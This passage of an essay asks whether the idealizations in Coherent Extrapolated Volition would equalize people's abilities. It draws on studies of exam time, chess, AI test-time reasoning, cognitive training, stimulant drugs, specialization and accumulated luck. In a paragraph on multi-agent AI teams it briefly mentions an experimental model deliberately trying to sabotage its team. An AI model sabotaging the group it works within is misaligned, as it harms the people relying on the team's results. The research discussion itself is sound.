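If time equalized understanding but not discovery, the improved population would still depend on a few people for its best ideas. But everyone else could follow and judge the arguments for those ideas, so they could be persuaded instead of having to defer. Deference might still make sense in deciding which half-formed ideas were worth a century of work, because nobody could check those yet.

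### Extra time in examinations

Examinations offer a modest test of these arguments because some candidates get extra time. *Test Accommodations for Students With Disabilities* (Sireci, Scarpati and Li, 2005) reviewed studies of this practice and found that extra time tended to raise all students' scores and to help students with disabilities more.

This apparent levelling is weak evidence about ability, because the extra time may remove an obstacle that has little to do with mathematics. A student with dyslexia, for example, may understand the mathematics well but need longer to read the question. In a later review, *Extended Time Testing Accommodations for Students With Disabilities*, Lovett (2010) criticized how freely schools granted extra time, partly because it can also help students without disabilities.

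*Impact of Fewer Questions per Section on SAT I Scores* (Bridgeman, Trapani and Curley, 2004) bears more directly on gaps in ability. The SAT is an American university entrance test, scored from 200 to 800 in each subject. The researchers removed questions from some sections of the real test without changing the time limit, which gave students up to about 50% more time per question. Average scores rose by less than 10 points on the verbal test and less than 30 on the mathematics test. High scorers tended to gain more than low scorers, and students who scored 400 or below gained nothing.

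This is probably because strong students had been running out of time on questions they could solve, while weak students had been facing questions they couldn't. But we can't infer the effect of a few extra years from the effect of a few extra minutes, because a little more time can widen a gap that unlimited time would close, as in the example of repeated tries.

Testing experts distinguish timed tests from power tests, on which everyone has time to finish. Gernsbacher, Soicher and Becker-Blease (2020), in *Four Empirically Based Reasons Not to Administer Time-Limited Tests*, explain that scores on a power test reflect only accuracy, whereas scores on a timed test reflect both accuracy and speed. People get very different scores even on power tests, so speed can't explain all of the difference between them. Wilhelm and Schulze (2002), in *The Relation of Speeded and Unspeeded Reasoning with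 Mental Speed*, found that mental speed was more closely related to reasoning under time pressure than to reasoning without it. Making everyone equally quick would therefore probably narrow the gaps on timed tests more than on untimed ones.

### Fast and slow chess

Chess players compete at very different speeds, and their ratings measure skill well. Burns (2004), in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, studied blitz chess tournaments, in which each player had five minutes for the whole game, less than 5 percent of the usual time. Results at this speed still accounted for up to 81 percent of the variance in players' overall ratings. Players with only seconds per move can't search far ahead, so most of the difference between them seems to come from how quickly they recognize a good move.

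Burns also expected that having less time would narrow the gap between players, since the stronger player would lose the chance to calculate. The data supported this, though the effect was smaller among the best players. In *The Effects of Time Pressure on Chess Skill*, Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007) found the same narrowing in online games and world championship matches, where the difference between two players' ratings predicted the result less well as the time limit got shorter.

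By implication, both studies suggest that more time widens the gap between stronger and weaker players. The stronger player recognizes more and also calculates better, and a longer game gives those calculations more chance to affect the result. But both players get the extra time, so each faces better replies to their own better moves. Extra time might have a different effect on problems without an opponent.

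In *The Role of Intuition and Deliberative Thinking in Experts' Superior Tactical Decision-Making*, Moxley, Ericsson, Charness and Krampe (2012) gave stronger and weaker chess players positions that had a clear best move, and used a chess program to compare the first move each player considered with the one they finally chose. Both groups improved by thinking longer, on easy and difficult positions alike. Weaker players can therefore make good use of time, but this doesn't show that they would catch up with stronger players if they had more of it.

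### Thinking time in AI models

Researchers can give an AI model far more thinking time than they could ask of a person, by having it write out longer reasoning, revise its answer or make hundreds of separate attempts.

An early and influential experiment, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective Than Scaling Model Parameters* (Snell, Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2024), gave a small version of Google's PaLM 2 extra computation on competition mathematics problems. The model could either revise its answers or search among many partial solutions scored by a second model. On problems it could already solve some of the time, the small model could use the extra computation to outperform a model about 14 times larger that answered without it. On the hardest problems, the extra computation made almost no difference, and the larger model did better.

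In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) examined the reversal described earlier, in which a model trained on problems with checkable answers beats its original version when each gets one try but loses when each gets many. The originals needed tens or hundreds of tries to catch up. This training apparently made good solutions more frequent without adding new ones, and made some solutions rarer. Models trained instead on a stronger model's worked solutions gained abilities that the originals lacked. This fits Deutsch's view that people who fall behind need new concepts more than time.

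The pattern isn't universal. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that much longer training on a wider range of tasks produced a model that could solve some problems that the original failed no matter how many tries it had.

Both comparisons gave a model credit if any of its attempts was correct. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *Inference Scaling fLaws*, studied what happens when the check for correctness is imperfect. They had models write programs until one passed a set of tests, then examined whether that program worked. Weaker models more often produced programs that passed the tests but were wrong. Further tries can't remove such errors, because the model stops at the first program that passes. Even with unlimited tries, a weak enough model could not match a strong model's accuracy on its first try.

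Longer thinking can also make a model worse, and its effects differ between models. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema, Hägele, Chen and colleagues gave models simple counting questions padded with irrelevant details. Some models became less accurate as they reasoned for longer because they worked the details into their answers. Others ignored the details but were misled when a question resembled a famous problem.

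The 2026 comparison of Tmax-9B with GLM-5.2, described earlier, is consistent with this pattern, since extra tries narrowed the gap less on the harder tasks. Across these experiments, extra thinking closed gaps mainly when the weaker model could already solve a problem occasionally and someone else, rather than the model itself, could check the answers.

People might do better with extra time than these models did. In most of the experiments with repeated tries, the model started over on each attempt, so it couldn't learn from its failures. A person who spends a year on a problem remembers what didn't work, reads about related problems and may come back with a new idea. CEV would give people years or decades of this kind of thinking, and no experiment on a model has allowed anything comparable.

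The gaps between people may also differ in kind from the gaps between models. Snell and colleagues compared models that differed about fourteenfold in size, but human brains vary far less. Patel mentions a correlation of about 0.3 between skull size and IQ, which would account for only 9 percent of the variation in scores. If people differ mainly in what they have learned and how they have practised, Yue and colleagues' models may be the better comparison, and time might close many of the gaps. But a small model on the hardest problems would be the better comparison if some people's brains are organized in a way that makes certain ideas impossible for them. Nobody yet knows how much each of these contributes to the differences between people.

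## Becoming the people we wish we were: chosen improvements

CEV's third improvement is that people would be "more the people we wished we were". One person may wish for a better memory, another for a kinder temper, and a third may be content already. The improvement's effect on a gap in ability therefore depends on what people want as well as on where they start.

Yudkowsky distinguishes "human", which is what we are, from "humane", which is what we, being human, wish we were. He mainly had character in mind, and his examples are about hatred and kindness. But he also says everyone has parts of themselves they would change if they could, and his wording doesn't exclude a wish to reason better.

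### Matching the ablest, diverging or staying put

Suppose two people have abilities of 50 and 90 on some scale. If everyone wants to be as able as the ablest person, and that person is content at 90, the first rises to 90 and the gap disappears because of people's own wishes. If the ablest person wants to reach 120, the outcome depends on what the others meant. Those who wanted to keep level with the ablest would also reach 120, while those who wanted only the ablest person's present level would stop at 90, 30 points behind. If everyone wanted to be better than everyone else, idealization could satisfy at most one of them.

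People may also want different abilities. Imagine twins who both score 60 in mathematics and 60 in music, and who can each gain 30 points. One puts all 30 into mathematics and the other puts them all into music. They are now 30 points apart in each subject, but neither is more capable overall, and each has reason to trust the other in one subject. If one twin had chosen foresight and the other singing, their totals would still be equal, but the first would be better at judging a new constitution.

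Some people might want no increase. If the person at 50 refuses and the person at 90 rises to 120, the gap grows from 40 points to 70. If the more capable person refuses and the less capable one accepts, the gap shrinks. Someone who refused would have less reason to complain about the gap, but as much reason as anyone to rely on the more capable person's judgment.

It is unclear whether CEV would respect a refusal. Yudkowsky wants the extrapolation to consider only the desires and parts of someone's personality that the person would want considered, which suggests that CEV would. But the extrapolated person would know more and think faster, and might stop refusing. A person who turned down greater intelligence for fear of being lonely might accept it after learning that the fear was groundless. So the person's answer could depend on whether the AI asked before or after the other improvements.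 Yudkowsky also wonders whether an older and wiser mind could choose to grow back into a six-year-old's. If it could, people who had reached the same level might not stay there.

Many people don't know who they want to become, and Yudkowsky thinks this uncertainty can make hundreds or millions of their other decisions unpredictable. His scheme gives less weight to unpredictable wishes, so people with a settled ideal for themselves might have more say than the undecided, whatever their ability. The wish to be better can also make a choice predictable. In his example, someone who can't choose between Detroit and Salt Lake City would predictably move to Australia if they were nicer.

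### Which traits people want to change

Some evidence about what people would choose comes from research on whether healthy young people would take drugs to improve their own social, emotional and cognitive traits. In four studies, Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008, *Preferences for psychological enhancements*) found that people were much more reluctant to improve traits they thought fundamental to who they were, such as social comfort, than less fundamental ones, such as concentration.

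Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008) lists all 19 traits by how fundamental people considered them. They considered reflexes the least fundamental, followed by rote memory, wakefulness, and ability in foreign languages and mathematics. They considered kindness the most fundamental, followed by empathy. Their most common worry about the drugs was authenticity.

If people chose their improvements on this pattern, they would raise many of the abilities that tests measure and leave their characters mostly alone, nearly the reverse of what Yudkowsky hoped for. But someone can want to be kinder without wanting a pill to make them kinder. *Pills or Push-Ups?* (2015) reports that the public sees drugs as fundamentally different from mental training, exercise and sleep, even though their effects on mental performance are similar in size.

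People's choices also depend on how an improvement is described. When Riis and colleagues used advertising slogans that described a drug as enabling a person's fundamental self instead of enhancing it, people no longer preferred to change less fundamental traits. An AI that estimated people's wishes about themselves might also get different answers depending on how it described an improvement. Riis and colleagues also found that people's moral views strongly predicted whether they wanted a drug to be legal, but not whether they would take it. The improvements people would allow for everyone may therefore be a poor guide to the ones they want for themselves.

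These findings compare traits, but whether an improvement narrows or widens a gap depends on who wants it. Teodorini, Rycroft and Smith‐Spark (2024), in *Perceived cognitive performance in off‐prescription users of modafinil and methylphenidate*, distinguish two possible motives for taking these drugs without a prescription. People might feel they perform poorly, or they might want to improve performance that is already good. If the drugs worked, the first motive would tend to narrow gaps and the second to widen them.

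Competition is another possible motive. Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, cite evidence that working adults have become more willing to try these drugs as competition for jobs has increased. Someone who takes a drug only to keep up with rivals might want no improvement if the rivals stopped.

### Choosing the next improvement

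In Yudkowsky's proposed stepwise procedure for defining wisdom, each improved self helps choose the next improvement. A person who chooses well at the start may choose even better the next time, so a small early advantage could compound.

The table shows how ability grows under three rules for two people who start at 100 and 120. With compounding, each round raises a person's ability by a percentage equal to a tenth of its current level, so by 10 percent at 100 and 12 percent at 120. With diminishing returns, each round adds 1,000 divided by the current level, or 10 points at 100 and about 8 at 120. With a shared limit, each round closes a fifth of the person's remaining gap to 200.

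| Rule | Start | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compounding | 100 and 120 | 180 and 249 | 613 and 1,726 |
| Diminishing returns | 100 and 120 | 143 and 157 | 175 and 187 |
| Shared limit | 100 and 120 | 167 and 174 | 189 and 191 |

Compounding turns a 20 percent lead into a nearly threefold lead. A shared limit almost closes the gap in ten rounds. Diminishing returns narrow it much more slowly, from 20 points to 12 after ten rounds and to just under 5 after a hundred.

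Nobody knows which rule self-improvement would follow. If everyone knew what the AI knew about the effects of each improvement, an early advantage in choosing would come only from better judgment, so the advantage might be smaller. Yudkowsky says the process can reach a steady state, where the improved self would choose the same definition of wisdom again. That could stop an advantage from compounding, but two people might still settle at different levels if each was satisfied with their own.

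Repetition also strengthens the objection that CEV's result depends on the order in which a person's abilities rise. Someone who first became more empathetic might then want different improvements from someone who first became more analytical. The order can also leave two people unequal in ability even if they began as equals and received the same improvements. Suppose one improvement doubles a person's ability and another adds 50 points. Someone who starts at 100 and doubles first reaches 200 and then 250, while someone who starts at 100 and adds first reaches 150 and then 300.

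If the AI considered every possible order of improvements, its predictions about a person might spread too widely to be useful. A defender could reply that some wishes, such as the wish not to die in a plague, would survive any order. Where humanity's course is unpredictable, Yudkowsky wants CEV to leave options open and wait for people to decide.

### Who gains most from training

Existing methods of improving people's minds are far weaker than anything imagined in CEV, but researchers can measure whether strong or weak performers gain more from them. *Most evidence for the compensation account of cognitive training is unreliable* (Smoleń, Jastrzebski and colleagues, 2018) describes two rival accounts. On the magnification account, the strongest people gain most because they have more mental resources to put into learning a new skill. On the compensation account, the weakest gain most because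 the strongest are already close to the best they can do.

Most of the evidence for compensation comes from studies in which people who scored lower before training gained more from it. In one study of 20 older adults, the correlation between starting score and gain reached −0.89. Smoleń and colleagues argue that such results mostly reflect regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low scores to be followed by scores closer to the average.

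Suppose two equally able people take a test on which each would average 100. One has a lucky day and scores 105, and the other has an unlucky day and scores 95. If they retake it without training, both can expect to score about 100. The lower scorer will seem to have gained 5 points and the higher scorer to have lost 5.

In symbols, the first score is *V* + *e*₁, a person's true ability plus an error. The second is *V* + *G* + *e*₂, where *G* is the true gain. The measured gain is the difference between them:

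(V + G + e₂) − (V + e₁) = G + e₂ − e₁

The error *e*₁ raises the first score and lowers the measured gain by the same amount, so first scores and measured gains tend to correlate negatively even if weak and strong people truly gain equally.

Smoleń and colleagues simulated this case with a variance of 1 for true ability, 0.5 for true gains and 0.49 for the error in each measurement. True gains were unrelated to ability, but the correlation between measured ability and measured gains was −0.49/√(1.49 × 1.48), or about −0.33. This would have been statistically significant with 48 or more simulated people.

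One remedy is to measure people's starting ability with a separate test, which has its own errors. In the simulations, this removed the false compensation but also made real compensation look about half as strong as it was. A statistical model that estimated true ability from several tests gave nearly the right answer in both cases. As of 2018, Smoleń and colleagues knew of no training study that had correctly used such a method to show compensation.

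Traut, Guild and Munakata (2021), in *Why Does Cognitive Training Yield Inconsistent Benefits?*, pooled 82 correlations between starting ability and gain from 25 papers. The average was −0.45, which suggests compensation, where people who start lower gain more, but the results varied so much that they called the evidence inconclusive. All the studies measured gains as differences between scores, so regression to the mean probably accounts for part of the average. It may account for most of it, since a simulation without any compensation produced −0.33, though the size of the distortion depends on how noisy each test is.

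Traut and colleagues also describe an experiment by Lövdén and colleagues that showed both patterns. Differences in memory shrank after people learned a memory strategy, then grew as they practised. Perhaps the strategy gave weaker people a method that stronger people already had, and those who could do more with the method then gained more from practice. Regression to the mean biases results towards compensation, so it can't easily explain why the differences later grew. But Traut and colleagues caution that learning the strategy first may have changed the effect of the practice.

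Newer studies have not settled the matter. In a randomized trial of industrial workers, *Effects of cognitive and stress management training* (2023), the benefit seldom depended on initial scores, although night-shift workers with low initial scores gained most. *Executive attention training effects in children aged 4 and 6 years* (2025) reports that the older children improved more on the practised task, and the younger ones on less similar tasks. A systematic review of training for people with Parkinson's disease, *Prognostic factors for cognitive intervention responsiveness in Parkinson's disease* (2026), found larger gains among those with lower initial scores. It rated the certainty of this evidence as low to very low, and also warned that the pattern might partly be a statistical artefact.

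The gains may also be too narrow to tell us much about idealization. *Can we enhance working memory?* (2024) pooled 33 comparisons covering 2,729 people and found that working memory training raised fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, by 0.007 standard deviations, which is effectively zero. The training doesn't seem to improve anyone's general reasoning, regardless of who gains most from it.

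### Drugs, and a gap that closed from above

Drugs have somewhat broader effects than training, but their effects are also small. Roberts and colleagues combined 47 studies in which healthy adults who were not sleep-deprived took a stimulant or a placebo before mental tests. Methylphenidate, which doctors prescribe for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), raised performance by 0.21 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 58th percentile. Its effects on recall and sustained attention were about twice as large. Modafinil, a drug for narcolepsy, raised performance by 0.12 standard deviations, and dextroamphetamine had no clear effect. More than 20 other papers lacked usable data, and many of them had found no effect, so the true averages may be lower.

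Stimulants could help weak performers a lot and strong performers not at all, and an average would not show the difference. According to a common theory, people think best with a moderate amount of dopamine and norepinephrine, two chemicals that carry signals in the brain. Stimulants raise both, which helps people who have too little and may harm people who already have enough. If weak performers usually have too little, stimulants should narrow the gap between them and strong performers.

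Some experiments support this. *Cognitive enhancement by drugs in health and disease* (2011) cites several in which healthy people with poor working memory benefited most. In *A positron emission tomography study of nigro-striatal dopaminergic mechanisms underlying attention* (2013), methylphenidate improved sustained attention in low performers, whether or not they had ADHD. High performers did not improve, but they may have had little room to on that test.

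It is less clear that poor memory goes with low dopamine. *Striatal dopamine dissociates methylphenidate effects on value-based versus surprise-based reversal learning* (2022) reports that methylphenidate's effect depended on how much dopamine a person's brain could make. But van den Bosch, Hezemans and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence for absence of links between striatal dopamine synthesis capacity*, found that this capacity was unrelated to working memory. *Neuropharmacology of language* (2026) still treats the question as open. If the 2022 and 2023 findings are both right, the people methylphenidate helps most may have no worse working memory than anyone else, so the drug could change who is ahead without narrowing the gaps.

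Findings on learning are also mixed. *Effects of methylphenidate on reinforcement learning depend on working memory capacity* (2021) suggests that methylphenidate may make people with good working memory adjust less to each new result, and people with poor working memory adjust more. Adjusting more may not help the second group, because someone who reacts strongly to every result is easily misled by chance. In *Striatal dopamine can enhance both fast working memory, and slow reinforcement learning* (2025), the drug sped up learning more in people who could make more dopamine, but the result was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

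Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, tested the drugs on harder problems. They gave 40 adults methylphenidate, modafinil, dextroamphetamine and a placebo in separate sessions at least a week apart, without telling them which was which. The puzzles in each session required participants to choose the most valuable set of items a bag could carry. On the drugs, participants generally worked longer and moved more items in and out of the bag, but each move added less value and their final choices were worth slightly less.

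The drugs also narrowed the differences between people in how much value each move added, by more than half for methylphenidate. People who were above average on the placebo were often below average on a drug, with correlations of −0.43 for methylphenidate and −0.55 for modafinil. Bowman and colleagues attribute this to less systematic choices, which hurt the best performers most, while weaker performers benefited from the extra effort.

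They argue that this was not regression to the mean, because participants took the drugs and the placebo in random order. Random order alone doesn't rule it out, since a person's lucky session will usually look better than their other sessions, whatever the order. But if luck were the explanation, the spread of scores should be about the same in every session, and the best performers should fall back towards the average, not below it.

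The drugs therefore closed the gap partly by making the best performers worse, which nobody would call an idealization. If the participants had known their results in advance and been free to choose, the strongest would presumably have refused the drugs, and some of the weakest might have taken them. The gap would still have narrowed, but only because the weaker people improved.

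## Growing up together: sharing, specialization and new differences

CEV's fourth improvement is that people "had grown up farther together". Growing up together can make people more alike, because they pick up one another's methods, but it can also make them less alike, because someone who can ask a doctor has less reason to study medicine.

Yudkowsky wants the AI to model how people influence one another partly for accuracy, since people live among others. He also hopes that social life helps make people nicer. He concedes that social interaction is probably too complex to predict in detail, but thinks the same is true of a single person's wishes. He adds that CEV might exclude some social forces as not worth extrapolating, such as a search for the most appealing trash-talk television show. He does not discuss how growing up together would affect differences in ability.

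### What spreads from one person to another

Suppose Maya has found 30 useful methods and Tom has found 10, with 5 in common. If each learns four fifths of what only the other knows, Maya ends up with 34 methods and Tom with 30. The gap falls from 20 methods to 4 because Maya has more to teach. In general, if both learn a share *s* of what only the other knows, the gap shrinks to 1 − *s* times its original size. Sharing narrows the gap less if Tom is the slower learner. If he learns three fifths of what only Maya knows while she learns all of what only he knows, he ends up with 25 methods and she ends up with 35.

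Some kinds of knowledge and ability are easier to share than others. A method spreads easily if people can use it without repeating the discovery. The rule that solves Ramanujan's house puzzle takes a minute to explain, and so does the three-rope way to reach a banana. A correction also spreads easily if the listener can check it. But explaining the puzzle's rule does not pass on the insight that produced it, and people cannot share their working memory. Judgment about when to use a method is probably in between, since people can describe it but seem to learn it mostly through practice.

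Methods can fail to spread even among people who work side by side. *Workplace Knowledge Flows* (Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues, 2020) studied a company that sells television, phone and internet services to people who call in. Calls went to sales agents at random, so everyone in a division had the same opportunities. Yet agents at the 75th percentile brought in about 48 percent more revenue per call than those at the 25th.

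The researchers divided 653 agents into four groups and gave each agent a randomly chosen partner. In one group, partners held short meetings with worksheets that prompted them to discuss difficult calls and ask for advice. In another, partners could earn rewards for raising their joint sales. A third group had both meetings and rewards, and the fourth had neither. According to the published version, average sales rose by more than 15 percent among agents encouraged to seek advice, and the gains lasted at least 20 weeks after the experiment ended. Rewards alone raised sales only while they were available, which suggests that they increased effort rather than knowledge.

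Weak agents with strong partners gained most, while the strong partners' sales stayed about the same. The spread in productivity narrowed, largely because the weakest agents improved. On most worksheets, agents had written down specific techniques, such as how to pitch a bundle of products or what to do when a customer failed a credit check. The agents who did this made the largest lasting gains.

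Before the experiment, agents already knew who the best sellers were and believed their help would be valuable. One agent said an "intimidation factor" had stopped her from asking for it. People who had grown up together for decades would presumably overcome this, so more of their knowledge might spread. But strong agents also improved when they had strong partners. If people chose their own partners and the strong chose one another, sharing would probably do less to close the gap.

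A group can beat its average member more easily than it can match its best one. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* summarizes decades of research showing that human teams can do as well as their best member if they know who that is and if someone with the right answer can show that it is right. When teams don't know who the expert is, they usually do better than their average member but don't match their best.

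In the paper's experiments, teams of four AI models discussed a problem for four rounds and then voted. On standard tests, the teams scored between 6.3 and 41.1 percent lower than their best member, even when the researchers told them which model was the expert. A 25 percent shortfall would mean getting 60 questions right when the best member alone would get 80. The models tended to compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's, and larger teams did worse. Compromising also limited the damage when one model was trying to sabotage the team.

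These tests measured the team's decision, not whether the weaker models had learned anything, so they provide less evidence about levelling than the sales experiment does. They do suggest that talking is not enough to bring everyone up to the best member's level. The need to demonstrate the right answer could be a serious obstacle for an extrapolated population, since answers to its hardest questions, such as the choice of a constitution, are hard to check.

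### Why equals would specialize

Economists have a standard explanation of why people with the same abilities acquire different skills. In *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, Becker and Murphy (1992) assume that workers start out "intrinsically identical" and become different by investing in different skills. A doctor uses the same surgical training in every operation, so a month of it is worth more to someone who operates every day than to someone who operates twice a year. Becker and Murphy have "no doubt" that such acquired differences matter far more than inborn ones, but they assume this in their model and do not test it.

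Suppose Iris and Nora have identical abilities and must each answer yes-or-no questions, half about medicine and half about engineering. Someone who has not studied a subject guesses and is right half the time. Every five months spent studying a subject removes three fifths of the remaining errors, so a person is right 80 percent of the time after five months and 92 percent after ten. Iris and Nora each have ten months to study.

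If Iris and Nora each divide their time equally between medicine and engineering, each is right 80 percent of the time in both subjects. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right, so comparing answers won't help unless they can work out who is right. If Iris studies only medicine and Nora only engineering, and each takes the other's word outside her own subject, each is right 92 percent of the time in both subjects.

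Iris's best choice depends on Nora's. If Iris had nobody to ask, ten months of studying medicine would leave her right 92 percent of the time in medicine and 50 percent in engineering. She would average 71 percent, compared with 80 percent if she studied both. But if Nora has become an engineer and Iris can ask her, Iris averages 92 percent by studying only medicine and 86 percent by dividing her time.

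Without help, the two are now 42 points apart in each subject. As with the twins who chose mathematics and music, neither is more capable overall.

### When learning is cheap

Specializing becomes less useful as study time increases. The table shows how often Iris and Nora give the right answer, averaged over both subjects. The last column assumes that they misunderstand each other one time in twenty, and that whoever asked then has to guess.

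| Study time each | Both study both subjects | Specialize, perfect advice | Specialize, some advice lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 80.0% | 92.0% | 91.0% |
| 20 months | 92.0% | 98.7% | 97.5% |
| 40 months | 98.7% | 100.0% | 98.7% |
| 80 months | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.7% |

If some advice is lost, specializing has no advantage at 40 months and is worse at 80. If Iris and Nora could learn everything without time or effort, both would know all of medicine and engineering, so neither would have anything to ask the other.

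The result therefore depends on how far CEV's first two improvements go. Under Arbital's wording, nobody would need to specialize in anything the AI already knew. Yudkowsky's version gives people only a limited number of extra years, so they would still have to choose what to study.

A moderate increase in knowledge might even make people specialize more. Becker and Murphy model output per person, after subtracting the costs of working together, as

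y = A·H^γ·n^θ − λ·n^β

where *H* is people's general knowledge, *A* is the level of technology and *n* is the number of people who divide up the work. The exponent θ measures how much time spent learning a skill improves it. If θ is zero, *n*^θ is always 1, so dividing up the work gains nothing. The last term is the cost of coordination, which rises with *n*. If θ is positive, a rise in *H* makes a larger team worthwhile, with each member covering a narrower range of tasks. This fits the history of medicine. Becker and Murphy estimate that no more than 15 percent of physicians in the nineteenth century were specialists, compared with more than 75 percent of American physicians by about 1990.

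The table seems to show the opposite, but it keeps the number of subjects at two, and new knowledge usually creates new subjects. If study time rose from 10 months to 40 while the number of subjects rose from two to eight, someone who studied everything would still have five months for each and be right 80 percent of the time. Becker and Murphy also assume people have a limited capacity to absorb knowledge. Improved people would stop specializing only if their capacity to learn grew faster than the number of things worth learning.

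Growing up together could also make specialization easier by making people more willing to rely on one another. Becker and Murphy say coordination costs depend partly on trust, and altruism within traditional families made an extensive division of labour easier. People who had become kinder and spent decades together might trust specialists more than we do.

But some work is hard to divide. Few paediatricians specialize in a single common disease, because parents often don't know what is wrong with their child and would have to visit several specialists. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) describes a similar pattern in AI, where teams of models tend to help with tasks that split into separate parts but can do worse than a single model when each step depends closely on the others. Writing a constitution may also be hard to divide, because a change to the courts can affect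 what the legislature should be allowed to do.

### Different approaches to the same problem

People with equal ability also have a reason to work differently when nobody yet knows the answer to a problem. In Kitcher's *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), chemists want to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography or build models by guesswork, and everyone agrees that crystallography is more likely to succeed. Every chemist therefore rationally chooses crystallography, so nobody tries building models, and the structure remains unknown.

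Suppose crystallography has at most a 60 percent chance of finding the structure, however many chemists use it, model-building has at most a 30 percent chance, and at most one of the two methods can work. In one of Kitcher's formulas, *n* chemists using a method achieve a fraction 1 − e^(−*kn*) of its full chance, where *k* measures how much each extra person helps. If *k* is 0.5, ten chemists who all use crystallography have about a 60 percent chance of finding the structure. If four of them build models instead, the chance is 83 percent.

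Kitcher also asks whether selfish chemists would divide themselves this way. He supposes that whoever finds the structure wins a prize, and that everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of being that person. As one method gets crowded, the other becomes more attractive. Here, seven chemists would settle on one method and three on the other, with an 81 percent chance of success, close to the best possible. But if a method needs many people before it makes any progress, a single chemist gains nothing by switching to it, and a large community can get stuck on one method.

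The chemists in Kitcher's example have the same evidence and agree about which method is better, but they would probably end up with different skills. Someone who has spent years building models knows things that a crystallographer doesn't. This follows from the example, although Kitcher is concerned with the chance of success, not with what the chemists learn.

People can also agree too quickly. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have proved that no force could be strong enough to move the continents. Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept defending continental drift, and Kitcher thinks science was better off for it. If every apparent correction had spread to everyone at once, perhaps nobody would have continued the work. Fully informed people might avoid this mistake by agreeing on which theory was more likely while some of them still developed the other.

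### How luck accumulates

Specialists are good at different things, but shared life can also put one of two equally talented people ahead overall. In 1968, the sociologist Robert Merton described what he called the Matthew effect, in which scientists who are already successful find it easier to succeed again. If only one of two equally talented scholars wins an award, the winner gains money and reputation, which make the next award easier to win.

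A small initial difference can have a large effect. Suppose two equally good teachers start with one student each, and every new student chooses between them with probability proportional to the number of students each already has. In the long run, there is an even chance that one of them will have more than three quarters of the students.

The Matthew effect is difficult to isolate in real careers, because people who keep winning may simply be more able. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) addresses this problem by studying a Dutch grant for recent PhDs. The funder scored every application and funded those above a threshold. Applicants just above the threshold had nearly the same scores as those just below it, so which of them won was largely a matter of chance.

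Twenty-six percent of the applicants who narrowly won the first grant later won a larger mid-career grant, compared with 10 percent of those who narrowly lost. After eight years, the narrow winners had received about €180,000 more on average, not counting the first grant, and 28 percent of them had become full professors, compared with 19 percent of the narrow losers. Part of the reason was that only 40 percent of the narrow losers applied for the mid-career grant, compared with 59 percent of the narrow winners.

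Bol and colleagues found that early luck produced a lasting gap in money and rank, but the winners did not pull ahead in publications or citations. If the same thing happened in an extrapolated population, its most prominent members might be no more capable than anyone else, and people who judged ability by reputation would trust the wrong advisers. The study covers only one funding programme, and the effect may be smaller elsewhere.

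Competition seems to help luck accumulate. WBHM's *Survival of the luckiest?* describes an experiment with around a hundred genetically identical mice that had the same resources early in life. The males soon separated into those with access to resources and those without, while the females stayed about equal, according to Michigan Public (2025). Females also had good and bad days, but these did not add up in the same way. The researchers concluded that competition magnifies the importance of luck. Mice are a distant analogy for idealized people, but the result shows that identical genes and equal early resources need not lead to equal outcomes.

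CEV might leave status contests out of the extrapolation, as it might leave out trash-talk television. That would remove one source of inequality, but also the prize that led Kitcher's selfish chemists to split between the two methods.

Luck would affect the AI's overall prediction less than it would affect any one version of people's future, because Yudkowsky wants the AI to extrapolate a range of possible outcomes. Iris might become the doctor in half of them and Nora in the other half. Two identical people would be equal on average across these futures, but in almost every one, some people would know more than others about any given question.

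## Whether improved people would let abler members decide

If people stayed unequal after idealization, or became unequal by specializing, they would have to decide whose judgment to follow. Writers on CEV have mostly argued about the earlier choice of whose wishes the AI should extrapolate.

### Why not extrapolate everyone?

In the eighth reader question at the end of the 2004 essay, Samantha Atkins suggests that the most desirable volition might belong to a rare individual or group, and that most people might come to share it if they were wise and smart enough. Yudkowsky replies that CEV tries to work out what people would decide if they were that wise and smart. If most people would come to share the vision of the rare few, extrapolating everyone should lead to it anyway.

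He grants that the extrapolated population might decide to weight people by wisdom and kindness. He strongly dislikes the idea because "it smacks of disenfranchisement", and he notes that a majority would first have to decide how to judge wisdom and kindness. He doesn't want the AI to look for people who consider themselves wise, and he thinks programmers who wrote in their own criteria would be taking over the world by proxy. If humanity's best were not good enough, he argues, they would need further extrapolation themselves, so "why not extrapolate everyone?"

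That last step is most convincing if extrapolation brings everyone to the same endpoint, because then it does not matter who is extrapolated. It would also work if extrapolation raised everyone above a threshold high enough for the questions they faced. But if extrapolation improved everyone by the same amount, the most capable people would still be ahead, and Atkins could ask her question again about the improved population.

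The 2011 LessWrong post *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic* proposes extrapolating the wishes of only a small group, such as Nobel laureates other than winners of the Peace Prize. It argues that scanning seven billion brains may be impractical, that laureates' wishes would conflict less, and that their character makes them more likely to turn out kind. It calls disenfranchisement "a drop in the ocean" compared with the joy and suffering at stake.

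The post concedes that a tribesman with an IQ of 80 might end up "in exactly the same place" as the laureates once he knew more and thought faster. But it argues that programmers might implement those improvements badly, so starting with people who need less improving would be safer. The first commenter objects that laureates differ from other people mostly in intelligence, and that CEV "already asks what we'd think if we were smarter". The commenter also doubts that great scientists have unusually good characters.

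The commenter's first objection assumes that becoming smarter would remove the laureates' advantage, but improving everyone by the same amount would not. The post's argument requires only some doubt about whether the improvements would make people equally capable. But relying on laureates as insurance has a drawback, because a botched idealization would leave their faults uncorrected too. According to the post, such a small group might also all fall under the influence of one person or ideology.

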